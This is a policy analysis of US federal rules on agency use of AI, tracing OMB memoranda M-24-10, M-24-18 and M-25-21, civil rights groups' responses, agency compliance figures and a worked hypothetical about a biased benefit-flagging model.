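The Leadership Conference welcomed M-24-10 on the day OMB issued it. In its *OMB Guidance Is Major Milestone in Advancing Equitable, Civil Rights Informed Future*, Maya Wiley said the memorandum put the Blueprint's principles "into practice across agencies" and reflected priorities of the civil rights community. She promised that the community would monitor how agencies carried it out and said the coalition would seek legislation on commercial AI. She did not mention the requests OMB had turned down.

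UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights organisation that had signed the coalition's comments, was more critical. In *OMB Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence Takes Two Steps Forward*, UnidosUS's senior director of policy, Laura MacCleery, praised the consultation requirements and the improvements in transparency. But she objected that officials could waive the safeguards, or avoid them entirely by deciding that AI had merely informed a decision. She warned that these "large loopholes could easily swallow the policy", given the pressures officials would face inside their agencies.

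MacCleery's concern seems justified, especially for uses that were not on OMB's list. A Chief AI Officer who wanted to exempt a listed use had to assess the system, tell OMB and publish the reasons. For an unlisted use, the agency could conclude that the AI was not a principal basis for the decision. It did not have to publish an explanation, and the public had no formal way to ask for a review. The coalition had asked for a right to seek designation, which would have helped in these cases.

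### A hypothetical example: flagging benefit claims for denial

To see how M-24-10 would have applied, suppose a federal agency pays a benefit directly to claimants. A machine learning model scores each claim and flags some for denial, and a caseworker then makes the decision.

1. **Classification.** Decisions about access to critical government benefits are on OMB's list, so the agency must presume that the model is rights-impacting. The Chief AI Officer might argue that the caseworker really makes the decision. If caseworkers accept 95% of the flags, that argument is weak.
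2. **Impact assessment.** The agency expects the model to cut the average wait from 60 days to 40. It records this benefit, the risk of wrongly denying people money they need, and the source and quality of the past claims it used to train the model.
3. **Testing.** It tries the model on 2,000 valid claims, half from Black claimants and half from white claimants. The model wrongly flags 100 claims from Black claimants (10%) and 40 from white claimants (4%).
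4. **Mitigation.** The agency finds that the model penalises people who have moved often, and that this works partly as a proxy for race. After it removes that information, the wrong flags fall to 50 (5%) and 40 (4%). The agency must decide whether the remaining gap is acceptable, because OMB set no threshold. If it could not adequately mitigate the risk of unlawful discrimination, it would have to stop using the model for these decisions.
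5. **Review and consultation.** An office that did not help to develop the model checks the assessment and test results. The agency also consults claimants and groups that represent them.
6. **Notice and appeal.** A claimant whom the agency turns down because of the model receives a notice with contact details and information on any right to appeal. The agency must explain the decision only if another law or policy requires it to. Where practicable, a person reconsiders the claim if the claimant contests the result, and claimants can ask for a human alternative to the model from the start.
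7. **Monitoring.** Staff learn not to accept the model's flags automatically. The agency keeps checking for discrimination and repeats its real-world tests at least once a year.

The Chief AI Officer could waive the opt-out if, for example, handling claims without the model would impose undue hardship on the agency. The officer would have to publish a summary of the waiver, but a claimant could not appeal it under M-24-10. If the agency had not finished the required steps by 1 December 2024, and had no waiver or extension, it would have to stop using the model until it finished them.

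If a state agency used the same model for a benefit it administers with federal money, M-24-10 would not require any of these steps unless the state was running the model on a federal agency's behalf. The state would have no duty under the memorandum to test the model for racial disparities before using it, or to tell claimants that a model had helped decide their case. The federal agency providing the money could make similar safeguards a condition of the grant, and OMB encouraged agencies to consider this but did not require it. Due process and anti-discrimination law would still protect claimants.

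## How did the coalition judge implementation, and what survived 2025?

On the first anniversary of EO 14110, in October 2024, the coalition welcomed agencies' progress and promised to scrutinise it. The evidence of compliance was mixed. By mid-December, OMB had granted extra time for 206 of the 227 AI uses that agencies had identified as affecting rights or safety. OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 after just over a year. The replacement kept the rule that agencies must stop using non-compliant AI, along with the requirements for testing, impact assessments and appeals. It dropped the duties to notify people and let them opt out, and removed the words "equity" and "bias".

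### The rules for buying AI

On 29 April 2024, a month after M-24-10 came out, the coalition and seven other organisations advised OMB on how agencies should buy AI. In *The Center for Civil Rights and Technology's Comments to OMB* (2024), they argued that vendors should have to show their systems were safe and fair, as agencies already had to. OMB set out its rules that September in M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024).

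| Request | M-24-18 |
|---|---|
| Hold the AI that agencies buy to M-24-10 | Agencies had to bring contracts for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into line by 1 December 2024. |
| Make vendors test for bias and share the results | Contracts had to require the results of discrimination testing "where appropriate". |
| Give agencies access to data and models for testing | Contracts had to allow enough access and time for real-world tests, or agencies could take detailed results from the vendor. |
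| Make vendors explain a system's limits and unsuitable uses | Agencies had to get the information they needed to comply with M-24-10, and to consider whether this included known limitations. |
| Use third-party audits | Vendors could supply third-party evaluations in place of their own discrimination tests. |
| Make vendors report harm promptly | "To the greatest extent practicable", contracts had to require reports of serious incidents within 72 hours, or another timely period. |
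| Supply draft contract language | OMB told the council of Chief AI Officers to consider collecting sample clauses for agencies to share. |
| Set benchmarks, with penalties for missing them | OMB suggested terms that would make vendors fix faults or return to an earlier version, and incentives for better performance. |

Most of the coalition's main requests appear in some form, but often with a qualification that left the decision to the agency. For example, an agency could decide that a vendor's discrimination results were not "appropriate" for a particular contract, though M-24-10 still required the agency to do its own testing. OMB also barred contract terms that would stop an agency from disclosing its test results, which could help outsiders check a system.

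### Could federal buying improve products for everyone?

Bagchi's hope for federal buying power had some basis. The government bought more than $100 billion of information technology in 2023, according to Gizmodo's *Federal Agencies Lack Critical Information About Some of Their Riskiest AI Systems*. But OMB excluded "common commercial products" with AI embedded in them, such as an ordinary word processor that suggests text. It covered versions of these products customised for an agency, and widely sold products whose main purpose was AI. A company could therefore comply by making a separate version for the government, without changing what it sold to anyone else.

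The 2024 inventories also suggest that agencies had not demanded much from vendors. Gizmodo found that commercial vendors alone had developed more than half of the 227 highest-risk systems. Agencies had no access to the source code of at least 105 of the 227, and no documentation on the data used to train and evaluate at least 25. The Veterans Health Administration was acquiring a model to predict chronic disease, but reported that it was unclear how the company had obtained the veterans' medical records used for the model.

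Vendors resisted giving agencies more information. The US Chamber of Commerce told OMB that the government should not request specific training data, and the software company Palantir asked for leeway in how vendors describe risks. Vendors generally preferred to provide scorecards, which summarise a model's data and methods without revealing trade secrets. Cari Miller, co-founder of the nonprofit AI Procurement Lab, called scorecards "not a bad starting point, but only a starting point".

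M-24-18 had little time to change any of this. OMB applied it to most other AI contracts only if the agency invited bids or renewed the contract on or after 23 March 2025. Eleven days after that date, OMB issued a new procurement memorandum, M-25-22. As Friedler and Selbst note, it still required contracts for high-impact AI to comply with the minimum practices. Bagchi's caution about federal buying was reasonable, but the policy did not last long enough to test it properly.

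### The coalition's anniversary assessment

In October 2024 the White House announced that agencies had completed on schedule all of the more than 100 tasks due in the order's first year. Bagchi cited the White House's count, wrote that it was good to see agencies working on bias and discrimination, and promised that the coalition would "work to ensure that they are sufficiently robust". Bagchi's article was a policy assessment, not an audit of what agencies had done.

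Some of the completed tasks matched the coalition's earlier requests. The White House listed housing guidance that covered tenant screening, Agriculture Department guidance on automated systems in benefits programmes, and meetings of federal civil rights offices. However, many of the tasks were completed by publishing a document. Issuing M-24-10 counted as a completed action, although agencies did not have to apply its minimum practices until December. Even if true, the White House's claim therefore showed little about whether an agency had tested a particular model for discrimination.

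Bagchi mainly criticized the order for not covering private companies or state and local governments. Congress had set up task forces and published roadmaps but had not passed meaningful safeguards. Bagchi singled out Senator Markey's AI Civil Rights Act as containing "the very guardrails around AI we've been calling for", and praised bills on deceptive AI content in elections and on diversity in AI research. Bagchi urged lawmakers to include civil rights in the package of AI legislation they were discussing for the end of the year.

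### What agencies had done by January 2025

M-24-10 required each agency to publish, in September 2024, either a compliance plan or a statement that it did not use AI and did not expect to. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, searched for these plans, and its *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans* (Tobin-Miyaji, 2024) reviews the 31 that were readily available. EPIC described this as "about half" of agencies, but its own count was 31 out of 50, or 62%.

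The review found one encouraging pattern, the wide use of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The coalition, which had rejected the framework as a substitute for the Blueprint, may have been less encouraged. The other findings were critical:

- **Vague plans.** The Energy Department mostly repeated OMB's instructions. The Securities and Exchange Commission planned to set up a working group to identify barriers to responsible AI use.
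- **Unhelpful inventories.** The Treasury's description of a chatbot named its software but not the people it was meant to serve.
- **Scattered policies.** To understand the Department of Homeland Security's 13-page plan, a reader needed another 41 pages of policy documents.
- **Too little oversight staff.** The Transportation Department's section on talent covered people to develop and deploy AI, but not people to evaluate it.

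Tobin-Miyaji also showed that a vague plan could leave out a tool with reported problems. The Social Security Administration's compliance plan did not mention Insight, which the agency uses to flag possible problems in disability decisions. In a survey by the agency's inspector general, 20% of responding staff who used Insight reported problems with the accuracy of its flags. The omission is good evidence of poor transparency but weaker evidence of poor compliance, because an agency can write a bad plan and still test its systems properly. The plans were also due more than two months before agencies had to follow the minimum practices.

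Agencies reported more than 1,700 AI uses in the 2024 use case inventory, up from 757 a year earlier, according to MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700*. They identified 227 as rights-impacting, safety-impacting or both. The CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* records that 206 of these (91%) had extensions of up to a year as of 16 December. Agencies most often wanted more time for independent evaluations, for mitigating emerging risks and for impact assessments. The Council's summary does not include a total for waivers.

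The government's chief information officer was more positive. Martorana (2025) reported in *AI in Action* that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of the rights-impacting and safety-impacting uses, and independent evaluations for more than 70%. Nearly half of the rights-impacting uses had a way to appeal, opt out or both. These figures are compatible with the number of extensions, since an agency that had completed all but one practice would still need an extension. But Martorana's statement that OMB granted extensions "in select cases" is misleading, because nine in ten uses had one.

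By 23 January 2025, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* contained 2,133 uses, of which 351 were rights-impacting or safety-impacting, up from the 227 that Gizmodo had analysed. The increase of 124 matches the number reported by the Justice Department, which had not yet published its inventory when Gizmodo did its analysis. The count of 206 extensions therefore probably excludes the department, even though policing was one of the coalition's main concerns.

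Agencies also classified their AI very differently. The Department of Veterans Affairs put 145 of its 229 uses in the two categories, while the Department of Health and Human Services put only 4 of its 271 there. The two departments do different work, which may explain part of the gap. They may also have interpreted "principal basis" differently. UnidosUS had warned that agencies could use this kind of judgement to avoid the safeguards.

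### The revocation and the defence of M-24-10

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked EO 14110 and EO 14091, the 2023 order on racial equity. M-24-10 stayed in place at first, but on 23 January he gave OMB 60 days to revise it and M-24-18.

On 6 March, while OMB was working on the revision, civil society groups defended M-24-10 in a letter led by the ACLU. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Call to Uphold OMB Guidance on Federal Agency Use Case Inventories* (2025), a separate letter of the same date, focused on transparency and credited M-24-10 and OMB's August 2024 reporting instructions with a major improvement in what agencies disclosed. Congress had required the use case inventories in the Advancing American AI Act.

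### M-24-10 and M-25-21 compared

OMB issued M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, on 3 April 2025. In it, OMB told agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" and adopt AI faster, but also to maintain safeguards for civil rights.

| Subject | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-compliant AI | Agencies had to comply by 1 December 2024, get an extension or waiver, or stop using the AI. | Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document compliance. They must stop using AI that does not comply, unless a waiver applies. |
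| Notice | Agencies had to tell people when AI led to an adverse decision about them. | OMB removed this duty. |
| Opting out | Agencies had to offer a human alternative where practicable. | OMB removed this duty. |
| Equity and bias | Agencies had to mitigate disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, or that reduced equity. | Agencies must look for adverse impacts, including possible breaches of civil rights law, and apply "appropriate mitigations". |
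| Appeals | Agencies had to provide timely human consideration where practicable. | Agencies must provide timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". |
| Consultation | Agencies had to consult affected communities. | Agencies must let users and the public give feedback "where appropriate". A customer survey could be enough. |
| Waivers | Chief AI Officers had to certify waivers every year, and agencies had to publish summaries. | OMB kept both rules. |

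The last row means that two of the coalition's gains from the 2023 comments survived. Agencies also still need a reviewer who did not help develop the system.

Removing notice weakens the right to appeal. In the earlier example of a model that flags benefit claims for denial, other laws may require the agency to tell claimants of a denial, but M-25-21 does not require it to mention the model. A claimant who does not know a model was involved is unlikely to argue that it made a mistake.

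OMB also made it easier to leave a system out of the rules. M-25-21 presumes that a listed use is high-impact only if the AI is a principal basis for the decision. Previously, the presumption applied whenever the AI would "significantly influence" the outcome. The agency in the example could argue that the presumption doesn't apply because its caseworkers make the decisions. That argument would not necessarily succeed, because OMB states that AI can be high-impact even with human oversight. OMB also removed election systems and many uses in education from the list, as Friedler and Selbst point out, and the list no longer names tenant screening. AI that affects access to housing or education can still meet the general definition of high-impact AI.

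Pilot programmes are exempt from the minimum practices if they are small and short and the Chief AI Officer approves them. Agencies must still apply the practices where practicable. When possible, people in a pilot must be able to opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed choice. Someone in a trial may therefore have more say over the AI than someone subject to the finished system.

### Were civil rights left behind?

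The coalition concluded that the new policy left civil rights behind. Friedler and Selbst instead emphasise "a surprising degree of continuity". They note that the definition of AI, the Chief AI Officers, the public inventories and the rule on stopping non-compliant AI all survived. They attribute this partly to legal factors. Congress had required OMB to issue guidance that addressed bias, and President Trump's own 2020 order on government AI, which President Biden never revoked, included civil rights. They also mention that some officials had worked on AI policy in earlier administrations, and that starting again would have meant another round of public comments.

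The two views are closer than they sound, because Friedler and Selbst also conclude that OMB probably weakened the protections against discrimination on purpose. They are cautious about that conclusion because M-25-21 is about 5,000 words shorter than M-24-10 and some of the missing text was repetitive. Their strongest evidence is that OMB removed the words "equity" and "bias" completely and no longer required agencies to address harmful disparities that might be lawful. An official could now claim to have made "appropriate" changes while doing very little.

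President Trump's position on disparate impact makes this worse. In Executive Order 14281 (2025), he stated that disparate impact liability violates the Constitution. Friedler and Selbst say this misstates current law. In the earlier benefits example, the model wrongly flagged more claims from Black claimants than from white claimants, though no one intended this. Under M-24-10, the agency would have had to consider whether the gap reduced equity, even if the gap was lawful. Under M-25-21, an agency that follows the president's view could decide there is no unlawful discrimination to address.

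The coalition is therefore right about the protections it cared about most, and Friedler and Selbst are right about the system for managing AI. That system still matters for civil rights because an agency that tests its model before using it may find errors that could hurt people, though agencies now have more freedom to decide which errors to take seriously.

### The 2026 deadline and the return to Congress

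Replacing M-24-10 with M-25-21 also gave agencies more time. The longest extensions under M-24-10 would have ended on 1 December 2025, but M-25-21 set a deadline four months later. Some systems could therefore have operated without all the minimum practices for 16 months after the original deadline and still complied with both memoranda.

By 3 April 2026 agencies also had to publish summaries of their waivers and of any decisions that a listed use was not high-impact, or state that they had none. They must be ready to show OMB how they have applied the minimum practices, but M-25-21 does not require them to publish their full impact assessments or test results. Outsiders therefore depend heavily on the annual inventories. When Friedler and Selbst wrote in 2025, it was unclear whether OMB would keep asking agencies to include risk information, as it had in 2024.

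In July 2026 the coalition asked Congress to legislate for bias testing and disparate impact liability. Unlike either memorandum, a statute could bind private companies and state governments, and a new president could not revoke it by executive order.
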